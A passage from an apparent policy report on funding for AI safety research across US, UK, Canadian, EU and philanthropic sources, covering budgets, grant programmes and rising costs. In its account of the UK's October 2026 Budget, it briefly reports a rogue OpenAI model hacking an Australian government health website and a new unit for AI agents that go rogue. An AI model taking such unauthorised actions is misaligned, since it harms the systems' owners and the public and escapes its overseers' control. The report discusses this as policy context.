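Congress gave NSF about $8.75 billion for 2026, although the administration had asked for a cut of 57% from the 2025 level of $9.1 billion. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that Murray called the administration's proposals for the science agencies and other programmes draconian, while Cole praised the package of bills for reining in "runaway spending". Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) quotes Murray's argument that cuts of this size would let America's competitors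 "do laps around us". Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, also defended the research budgets as necessary for competitiveness.

The administration tried again for 2027, requesting $4.0 billion, 54% less than Congress had just provided. The first time, it argued that NSF spent too much on subjects such as climate, clean energy and "woke" social science, and could make savings there while keeping AI and quantum research at existing levels. But a cut of more than half would have been hard to confine to those subjects, and could have affected AI safety research too. Universities use the same computer science departments, doctoral students and shared equipment for safety research as for other work, and NSF helps pay for all of them.

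The Senate's draft bill for 2027 would give NSF $8.8 billion. In *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*, Gerard (2026) reads the draft as a clear rejection of the proposed cuts, including a plan to end separate funding for science education. But if prices rise by 3% a year, that amount would be worth about 9% less than NSF's 2025 funding of $9.1 billion. Congress has twice resisted a cut of more than half, but has accepted this smaller loss with much less argument.

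NSF's grants have also been less secure than its budget. In January 2025 it stopped payments on existing grants for several days while it checked them against the president's executive orders, and resumed after a court intervened. That spring it cancelled well over a thousand grants, mostly on diversity or misinformation, saying that they no longer matched its priorities. A project on AI-generated misinformation could easily have been a target, but technical research on making AI systems reliable was not. Gil Ruiz of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns on science policy, welcomed safeguards in the 2026 law meant to make agencies spend the money as Congress intended. For 2027, the Senate committee complains of poor oversight of grants and would have NSF's inspector general review how recipients spend the money. Such a review is reasonable but may add to the paperwork.

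The clearest example of AI safety funding at NSF was small and temporary. In 2023, NSF started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It was worth about $20 million, roughly 0.2% of one year's NSF budget, and invited applications in 2023 and 2024. A programme like this can end without anyone opposing it, because somebody has to propose a new round after the last grants go out, and NSF's total budget looks the same whether or not anybody does.

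The administration has said it wants this kind of research. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the defence research agency DARPA together with CAISI and NSF. Technical safety research might do well with military funding, as early computing did, and universities already know how to work with DARPA. But the plan only makes recommendations and provides no money. *Super Intelligence*, NSF's page on its AI research, describes the aims as new discoveries, useful products for American business and a trained workforce.

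Congress may help more by paying for computers. On the day it approved H.R. 9363, the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law. The resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, is a shared pool of computing power, data and software for university researchers. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill too, said that without it advanced research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies. The committee also backed a bill for NSF to help train people to build trustworthy AI systems. The shared computers could attract the kind of broad support that keeps the farm experiment stations open, because university researchers in every state could use them, including those with no interest in safety, but the resource would not ensure that anyone used them to study safety.

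## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, with Canada and the European Union for comparison

British ministers set AISI's budget for several years at a time, so the institute avoids the stopgap laws and late appropriations that have held back CAISI. It also has far more money than CAISI. But in October 2025 the government planned to keep AISI's budget at £60 million a year until 2030, without adjusting for inflation. A year later, after a series of security incidents involving AI models, a new chancellor promised the institute another £120 million.

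### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such products. In November it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The £100 million was start-up money, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly budget. Spread over two years, it would have been £50 million a year.

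When it launched the institute, the government also promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Few new research bodies get a promise that long, but this one included no increases, and the government lost an election eight months later. The new Labour government kept the institute and gave it £66 million for 2025/26.

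That figure understates the support AISI receives. According to its website, AISI has priority access to national research computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which other budgets pay for. It has more than 100 technical staff and can draw on over £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

AISI's legal position is weaker than its finances. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT, so it has no separate legal existence, and ministers can change its share of the department's budget without a new law.

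### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the government said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias in data. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

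Most of the research continued. In mid-2026 the institute's website still listed alignment, control (keeping a system in check even if it is somewhat misaligned) and the ways AI could influence people's opinions, which is not a conventional security topic. The security services had a visible presence, as the interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Still, the institute seems so far to have lost little of its research without a security use, the kind that American computing lost when the Pentagon demanded military relevance. The main loss was work on bias, which other public bodies can fund.

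The new name did not bring an immediate increase in funding. In June 2025, four months after Kyle's speech, the spending review gave AISI £240 million over four years, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. That averaged £60 million a year, which was less than the institute already had. The name may have prevented a deeper cut, or made it easier to work with the Trump administration, which removed "safety" from its own institute's name the same month, but neither effect would be visible in the figures.

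### The flat plan

DSIT (2025) published the yearly amounts on 30 October 2025, and the table below gives them in millions of pounds. AISI was the only body listed whose budget stayed the same in all four years. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is Britain's version of DARPA, and the National Measurement System pays for the kind of work NIST's laboratories do.

| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Change over the whole period |
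|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | −9% |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 400 | +117% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 145 | +12% |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 679 | 720 | +8% |
| National academies | 217 | 219 | 235 | +8% |

AISI's money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations", according to a footnote. Maintaining current operations would be hard on this budget. At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 is worth £55.4 million in 2025/26 prices, which is 16% less than the institute's £66 million that year. More than half of the loss comes from the £6 million drop in the first year, and the rest comes from inflation. To keep AISI's purchasing power at its 2025/26 level, DSIT would have needed about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than it planned.

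Official inflation forecasts at the time seem to have been close to 2%. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) used them to conclude that the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main research funder, would be broadly flat after inflation in the later years, when it grows by about 2% a year in cash. If prices rise by 3% a year instead, AISI loses 19% in real terms.

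DSIT could have afforded to give AISI more. According to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*, the 2025 review increased the department's budget by an average of 2.8% a year after inflation until 2028/29. AISI's £240 million was about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT had for research over the four years. So keeping AISI's funding flat was a choice about priorities within a growing budget. DSIT didn't explain the £6 million drop, but the £66 million may have included one-off costs.

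DSIT also called the plan's figures a guide and reserved the right to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspent, and give more to those that did well. AISI could therefore gain or lose money. DSIT said it would look for chances to give ARIA more than the table shows, but it made no such offer to AISI.

Few people outside the institute would have noticed its budget shrinking. The June announcement gave the money as a single total, and the October table listed AISI in the bottom row. In June 2026, two months after the lower budget took effect, the institute's website still listed funding of £66 million a year.

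### Money for AI research outside the institute

Public funding for AI research in general was growing quickly. UKRI planned to raise its main AI budget from £143 million in 2026/27 to £397 million in 2029/30, and to spend another £101 million to £127 million a year on helping AI companies. The main AI budget is 2.4 times AISI's in the first year and, on the original plan, would be 6.6 times as large in the last. DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* describes the combined £1.6 billion as UKRI's biggest single area of investment.

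Some of UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI may pay for safety research. techUK's *First-ever AI Strategy for UKRI marks bold plan to make AI deliver* lists six priorities for the money, one of which is "responsible and trustworthy AI". The other five are about developing the technology, using it in research and business, training people and building infrastructure. The total covers all six, so it doesn't show how much safety research UKRI will fund.

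UKRI wants its programmes for government priorities to attract an average of £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money, and this target may work against safety research. A new method for designing drugs with AI could meet it easily, but few investors could profit from a new method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users, even though that might be worth more to the public. The US Department of Energy's advisers proposed a similar test for applied research in 1983, with the same flaw.

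University researchers can also apply for money that isn't tied to a government priority. The research council that covers computer science and engineering has £292 million for such grants in 2026/27 and £295 million in 2029/30, a real-terms cut of about 5% if inflation is 2% a year. In Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025), Paul Howarth of the Institute of Physics warned against hasty cuts to early-stage research that brings no instant reward.

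ARIA is a more promising source. It has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that looks for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. But ARIA designs its programmes to end after a few years, and it has no obligation to fund another on safety after this one.

### The Budget of October 2026

John Healey, the new chancellor, announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for testing new systems, research and technical standards.

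The institute's share was part of a much larger package. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association techUK, reports more than £700 million for AI, of which at least £415 million was for security. A biosecurity programme received £165 million, a centre for finding weaknesses in the country's computer networks £70 million, and the first phase of a "Cyber Shield" £60 million. Most of the security money pays for using AI to detect diseases or stop hackers, rather than for research on whether AI systems themselves are safe, so counting the whole £415 million as AI safety funding would greatly overstate the amount.

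The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security (2026). This unit's work is much closer to AISI's. It could take over urgent investigations, leaving the institute more time for research, or it could compete with the institute for the same few specialists.

The Treasury did not say how many years AISI's £120 million would cover. The figure is probably a total, because the Treasury described another sum as £10 million per year and said the AI Economics Institute's additional £23 million is for the next three years. The table assumes that the original £60 million a year continues and that prices rise by 2% a year.

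| Period covered by the £120 million | AISI's yearly budget | Value of the 2029/30 budget in 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, from 2027/28 | £120 million, then £60 million | £55 million |
| Three years, from 2027/28 | £100 million | £92 million |
| Four years, from 2026/27 | £90 million | £83 million |

In each case, AISI receives £360 million over the four years instead of £240 million, more than the £277 million it needed to maintain its purchasing power. The three-year version seems most likely, because the Budget came more than halfway through 2026/27 and the existing plan ends in 2029/30. Under that version, AISI's purchasing power in 2029/30 would be 40% higher than in 2025/26.

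AISI's funding afterwards depends on the baseline, the level from which the Treasury and a department begin negotiating the next budget. If the Treasury adds the new money to the baseline, the next negotiation would start from about £100 million a year. If it treats the money as a temporary top-up, the starting point would still be £60 million, and AISI could face a 40% fall in 2030 without any minister proposing a cut. Like NIH after its budget doubled, it would then have staff and projects that it had taken on during the growth and could no longer pay for. The Treasury has not said which it intends. Rachel Reeves, the previous chancellor, had scheduled the next spending review for 2027, so AISI may find out before it has spent much of the money.

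A cautious director would probably spend a temporary funding increase on computing, equipment and short contracts, which are easy to stop. Long-term research needs permanent staff, so uncertainty about funding could push the institute towards testing even if nobody in government wants that.

### Why the institute got more money

The incidents of 2026 are the obvious explanation. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, connects the announcement with security incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, and with a rogue OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government health website. It also mentions serious flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Governments and companies around the world shut down sites on 22 October to protect themselves, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity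 lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the British government was among them. That was only two days before Healey's announcement, so the PHP scare can have had little influence on the amount, but the earlier incidents happened soon enough that they could have affected it.

AISI's record was also good. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the main developers and published its first report on trends in AI. Its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. DSIT was praising its own directorate, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly credited AISI with finding weaknesses in their models.

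The record does not explain the timing of the increase, however. Most of these achievements date from before April 2026, yet DSIT (2026) told Parliament in a memorandum in late May that the Treasury had given the department no extra money since the 2025 review. If good work had been enough, the increase could have come in the previous Budget, in November 2025.

Industry also supported the institute. techUK, which has more than 1,100 member companies, had asked for more AISI funding before the Budget and called the result "a welcome win". In ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), an executive at the software company Veeam called the £120 million and the Cyber Shield "hugely encouraging". Companies have much the same reasons to support AISI as to support CAISI.

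But the industry wanted other things more. In its submission, *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), techUK said its members' main request was a promise of no new business taxes. It also asked for a tax credit for investment in open-source AI and for help with smaller firms' costs of adopting AI, and got neither. Healey seems to have accepted the requests that suited his own plans. Industry support probably made the increase easier without causing it.

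The change of government is harder to separate from the incidents, because both came between the 2025 plan and the 2026 Budget. A new chancellor has more freedom to depart from his predecessor's plans. Healey had also been defence secretary, which may have made him receptive to security arguments. The £40 million for a unit to deal with rogue agents is the best evidence that the incidents mattered, since there would have been little reason to create one a year earlier. AISI's record and its good relations with industry help explain why so much of the new money went to an existing institute.

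The security label may have helped at this point, since AISI fitted into a package about protecting the country. The label isn't enough by itself, because AISI had the same name when DSIT planned to freeze its budget. ARIA's budget more than doubled in the same plan without one.

The British system also let the government react quickly. Healey promised the money within about three months of the July attack on Hugging Face, while in Washington CAISI was still waiting for Congress in December. A later chancellor could withdraw it just as easily. American energy research eventually lost most of the funding it gained after the 1973 embargo, so one increase in the year of the incidents is weak evidence of how much funding AISI will have in 2032.

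Regulation could change the institute's relationship with the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow louder. AISI gets early access to models because developers agree to provide it. If Parliament gave AISI the power to block a release, the institute would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but it might lose their support for its budget.

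### How much more Britain spends than the United States

Journalists have put AISI's budget at about six to eight times CAISI's. The range comes mostly from disagreement about CAISI's budget. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million into $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million, which is 5.9 times the $15 million estimate for CAISI that includes half of a two-year loan, and 8.1 times the $11 million in NIST's budget documents.

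Both ratios use AISI's budget for 2025/26. With the £60 million planned for 2026/27, they fall to 5.4 and 7.3. If AISI gets £100 million in 2027/28 and Congress gives CAISI the full $28 million the administration requested, AISI's budget would be about 4.8 times CAISI's. The gap in what the two institutes can do may be wider than the gap in funding, since technical salaries are usually lower in Britain and AISI's access to national computers comes on top of its budget.

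### Canada

Canada's federal budget of April 2024 provided C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI safety institute, which opened that November. The funding averages C$10 million a year, or a little over £5 million, which is less than a tenth of AISI's budget. The full C$50 million was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion AI package that the government announced at the same time, most of which was for computing.

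Canada's funding for its institute runs from 2024/25 to 2028/29. The fixed term protects the institute for a few years, and its supporters know when they have to make their case, but the funding stops unless the government makes a new decision by the spring of 2029. AISI would at least have a funding baseline to argue from. Canada's sum is also fixed in cash, so if it were spread evenly at C$10 million a year, with 2% inflation it would buy about 8% less in the last year than in the first.

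Canada's institute is too small to test every important model itself, but it can still do useful work by specialising and joining other countries' projects. Olson's argument about borders may explain why this is tempting, since Canada benefits from British research whether or not it pays for any. The same reasoning could persuade a Canadian finance minister that C$50 million was too much.

### The European Union

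The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It began work in 2024 with about €46.5 million, which the Commission took from existing programmes. Comparing that sum with AISI's budget is misleading because the office is mainly a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and its staff spend much of their time on guidance, codes of practice and supervision. It contracts out some of its technical work, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for help in assessing dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

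Most European research money comes from Horizon Europe, a programme of more than €90 billion that runs from 2021 to 2027. It funds projects on trustworthy AI but reserves no share for AI safety research, so the amount that safety research receives depends on which calls for proposals the Commission issues and which applicants win. "Trustworthy AI" can also include work on privacy, fairness and industrial reliability.

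Horizon Europe ends in December 2027, as does the Digital Europe programme, which supports some of the AI Office's work. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for Horizon's successor from 2028 to 2034, but member states and the European Parliament have to agree on the sum. In the UK, DSIT has set aside money for the successor's first two years, though it describes the programme's budget and scope as uncertain.

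A seven-year budget gives researchers more time to plan than a British spending review or an American appropriation, but it is slow to adjust. The Commission agreed the main sums for 2021 to 2027 before ChatGPT existed and has had to pay for new AI work largely by moving money from other purposes. The AI Office has an advantage over the British and Canadian institutes because the AI Act gives it duties that continue after 2027. The EU will therefore have to keep paying for supervision of some kind, but it has no similar obligation to pay for research.

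## Companies and foundations as payers, and the rising cost of the work

Private donors now pay for far more AI safety work than the British and American institutes do. The largest is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. AISI and CAISI together have about $90 million for 2026.

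### What the foundations' figures count

Spending on this scale is new. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The table below, in millions of dollars, comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grant-making platform, updates regularly. Manifund warns that many of the figures are guesses based on public statements, and that some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another.

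| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 column is much weaker than the 2025 one. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants.

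Even the better figures depend on what they count. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the full total of two funds, while the foundation's own $351 million leaves out some of what those funds pay for. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI, so the table slightly overstates that fund's contribution too. All these totals include training, policy work and community building as well as research.

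Commitments can also cover several years of spending. In 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Much of this nearly $300 million will pay for work in 2027 and later. Comparing $1 billion of such commitments with one year of AISI's budget therefore overstates the gap, although it would still be very wide after any reasonable correction.

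### What the laboratories spend

The leading AI developers do not publish comparable figures for their own safety research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in it but gives no sum. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the leading developers spent $400 million to $700 million on it in 2025. Outsiders have no accounts to check this against, so it is at best a guess about the order of magnitude.

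Even if companies disclosed more, it would still be unclear which spending to count as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer, began as alignment research and is still the main alignment technique. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so a company could reasonably count all of its cost as safety spending, or none of it.

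Headcounts have the same problem. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the people working in the field. A reader asked why it included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The author replied that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety, and might have guessed too high.

### Does private money make public money unnecessary?

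The laboratories are clearly best placed to do some research. OpenAI argues that it and its rivals are uniquely placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing. They can also put a fix straight into a product, and they gain when the fix makes the product easier to sell. A finance minister could fairly ask why taxpayers should pay for that work.

But the companies also choose which questions to study. OpenAI says that laboratories have no advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that independent teams should pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist before he co-founded Resolution. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, he and his colleagues argue that safety research inside the laboratories has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them experiments with current methods. Their other reason for staying outside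 the laboratories was that "We might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to making very capable AI safe, they expect it to be easier to say so as outsiders.

Irving and his colleagues were arguing that people should fund and join a rival to the laboratories' own teams, so they had reason to stress the laboratories' faults, but the incentive they describe is real. A company gains by fixing a flaw it can fix cheaply, but if it discovers one it can't fix, it has to choose between delaying a product and keeping quiet, so it may prefer not to look. Arrow's argument implies that companies will do too little research into fixable flaws, because rivals can copy the fix. It does not cover research that uncovers flaws the company can't fix, which may leave the company worse off than if it had not looked.

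This reply applies to companies but not to foundations, which have no product to protect and can move much faster than a government. Coefficient Giving approved the Resolution grant within six weeks of the first conversation, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. At October 2026 exchange rates, that grant is worth almost exactly the £120 million that the Treasury promised AISI that month. If public money is becoming less necessary, foundations are a better reason to think so than the laboratories.

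Foundations also depend on a few people for most of their money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for years. Resolution expects the next wave of donations to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors would have less to give if AI shares fell, and some could lose money if safety research led to strict regulation. Some funders try to avoid this conflict of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving says that when it acquires shares by investing in AI companies, it donates them by default to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

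Private funding can also shrink. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' joint body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023. The fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down, and no legislature or auditor is responsible for asking why. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in 2026.

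Foundations also can't easily get access to unreleased models. Resolution expects companies to refuse outsiders who lack strong security, and thinks that in some cases the company may not be the only one deciding. AISI, by contrast, already tests models before release. Donors have money to spare for now, but too few people to give it out. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers. So the best case for public money in 2026 rests more on access and independence than on a general shortage of cash.

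### Evidence on displacement

Displacement is hard to measure because governments and companies often fund the same promising fields at the same time. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen avoided this problem by studying defence research, where funding rises and falls largely for political and military reasons. They compared industries across the rich countries of the OECD over more than twenty years, and studied French firms separately. They predicted each industry's government funding from changes in the national defence research budget and how much the industry depended on that budget.

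A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6% more of their own money on research. Companies also employed more researchers, so the extra spending did not all go to higher pay. In an industry where companies spend five times as much on research as the government, a 5% increase in company spending would mean $2.50 of private research for each additional public dollar. Fieldhouse and Mertens found at most 20 cents for American civilian research, more of which takes place in universities and government laboratories.

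Other studies are less encouraging. In 2000, Scott Wallsten compared small firms that won research grants from a US government programme with rejected applicants and with eligible firms that had not applied. He found that the grants replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar, probably because officials had picked projects likely to succeed, which the firms would have paid for anyway. In 2011, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne used data on more than 8,000 American charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. Donations fell mainly because the charities put less effort into raising money, as donors hardly reacted to the grant itself.

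In 1998, Austan Goolsbee described a different kind of displacement. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists grows slowly, so when the American government spent more, a good part of the money went to higher pay for existing scientists. He calculated that ignoring this could make research policy look 30 to 50% more effective than it was. Companies without government contracts also had to pay the higher salaries.

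The defence result probably does not apply well to AI safety. Defence ministries pay companies to do research and later buy the product, so a company has good reason to add its own money. AISI and CAISI mostly employ their own staff, and neither buys AI systems in quantity. Wallsten's result is a reason for caution about grants for reliability research that a developer would do anyway. Goolsbee's result fits AI safety best, because experienced safety researchers are scarce. The founders of Resolution admit that they may worsen the shortage by trying to hire the same people as everyone else.

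Private money displaced public capacity when Irving and at least two other members of AISI's alignment team left to start Resolution, with more to follow. AISI lost some of the people who knew how to spend its budget, which was unchanged. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and the world may not have lost any research, since the same people are working on similar problems with more money.

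### The Alignment Project

Before leaving, Irving's team ran the Alignment Project, a fund that mixes public and private money. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, foundations and companies. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the support included £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions computing from Anthropic. Venture capitalists could also invest in companies with a commercial approach to alignment.

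The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving wrote that about 100 were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new backers then added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, or roughly one application in 13, at an average of about £450,000 each.

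The new money looks like crowding in, but nobody can say how much of it was additional. Only OpenAI has published how much it gave, and some backers might have funded similar research without AISI. AISI clearly provided proposals that experts had already read, which OpenAI gives as a reason for choosing the fund.

Applications went through two stages. AISI's researchers first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spent several weeks improving the proposal with one of those researchers, who took no part in the final decision. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board chose among them.

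The rules leave some room for funders to influence the outcome. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that any limits on publishing results depend on the project and its funder. Researchers keep their intellectual property, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others.

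OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection. This is believable for the first round, because the company announced its grant five months after applications closed, and another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer it. The projects AISI has described also look like research a company would be unlikely to do itself. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control.

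The advisory board's connections are more awkward. Its members include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won one of the grants. The advisers guide the fund's direction, and the rules require AISI to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, so neither connection shows that anyone acted improperly. In a field this small, a board without such connections would probably know much less. An application for money to investigate one of the fund's backers will be a harder test of its independence.

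Continuity has been a bigger problem so far than interference. In February 2026, the government promised a second round that summer in its announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there, but several of the people who had run the first round were leaving. The fund had nearly doubled its money, but researchers counting on a second grant would still feel the missed round as a cut.

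American universities can apply for purely public money from AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and NSF run with CAISI. Manifund reports that the programme funds research on interpretability, control and robustness, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. AI Forge seems to carry out the recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan.

### Payment in credits

Companies increasingly give computing or the use of their models in place of cash. The largest British example is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury is giving it £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits. Little of this is AI safety funding, but the arrangement is likely to spread to safety research. In October 2026, Nvidia promised five years of computing, which it valued at $250 million, for British research on the safety and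 security of AI agents.

A credit lets the holder use a company's models up to a certain value, normally at the company's own prices. The company pays only the cost of running the models. If that cost were half the price (an invented figure), £200 million of credits would cost the two companies £100 million, or less if the lab did not use them all. The lab can't use credits to pay salaries or to buy access to a competitor's model. It may also build its software around the donors' products and then have to pay full price once the credits run out.

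Credits are still worth having for research that uses a lot of computing, and they buy more if prices fall. But it would be misleading to describe a laboratory with £100 million of public money and £200 million of credits as a £300 million laboratory. Credits carry a further risk for an institute that tests its donors' models, because the company being tested would also supply the computing used in the tests.

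### What a fixed budget buys

Foundations and laboratories also affect public budgets by raising the price of research. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing to compete for staff. Resolution promises to pay well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, though it can't match the shares that laboratories give their employees. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. NIST has budgeted at most $169,279 for each of CAISI's new scientists and engineers.

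Testing has become more expensive too. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had spent about $109 running standard tests on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The same report put the cost for OpenAI's o1, from later that year, at about $2,767, because o1 works through a problem at length before answering and the tester pays for every word. An institute can save money by asking fewer questions, but it also has more models to test, and agents that work for hours need longer tests than chatbots do.

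No public body seems to publish a price index for AI safety research, so the one below is only a rough illustration. It is for a hypothetical institute that spends 60% of its budget on staff, 20% on running tests and 20% on everything else. In the first column, all prices rise by 2% a year, roughly the official British forecast. In the second, salaries instead rise by almost 14% a year for three years, from NIST's $169,279 to $250,000, the bottom of the range in those engineering advertisements. In the third, the cost of testing also doubles over the three years, either because each model costs more to test or because there are twice as many models. The budget shares and the doubling are assumptions.

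| What a fixed budget of 100 buys | All prices rise 2% a year | Pay catches up | Pay catches up and testing costs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| After two years | 96 | 84 | 77 |
| After three years | 94 | 76 | 67 |

In the last column, the institute loses a third of its capacity over three years and would need a 50% larger budget to maintain it. AISI could afford that if the Treasury's extra money raises its budget from £60 million to £100 million a year, but CAISI could not on a flat $10 million. Pay makes the biggest difference, and it is also the cost a government can most easily refuse to raise. Refusing keeps down the cost of each post but leaves more posts empty, so the institute loses capacity through having fewer staff instead of through higher costs. Not everyone leaves for money, however. The founders of Resolution said they moved mainly to bring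 theorists and engineers together in one large organisation.

The index could also be too pessimistic, because AI may make the research cheaper. Resolution is counting on AI systems to run experiments and help with proofs, which would let each researcher do more. But its founders planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if the approach works, mostly because automated research uses so much computing. The total cost of staying at the front of the field might then rise even if each result cost less.

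## Ways to protect a safety research budget

When salaries and testing costs rise, a safety institute needs a bigger budget just to do the same work. Legislatures have tried to protect research money so that supporters do not have to fight for every increase. They have established institutes by law, reserved shares of larger budgets, charged companies, promised money years in advance, and presented research as a matter of security or economic competition.

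### Founding an institute in law

If a law creates an institute, abolishing it takes another law. Jay Obernolte wants to give CAISI this protection through H.R. 9363. According to MeriTalk, he argues that it is unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

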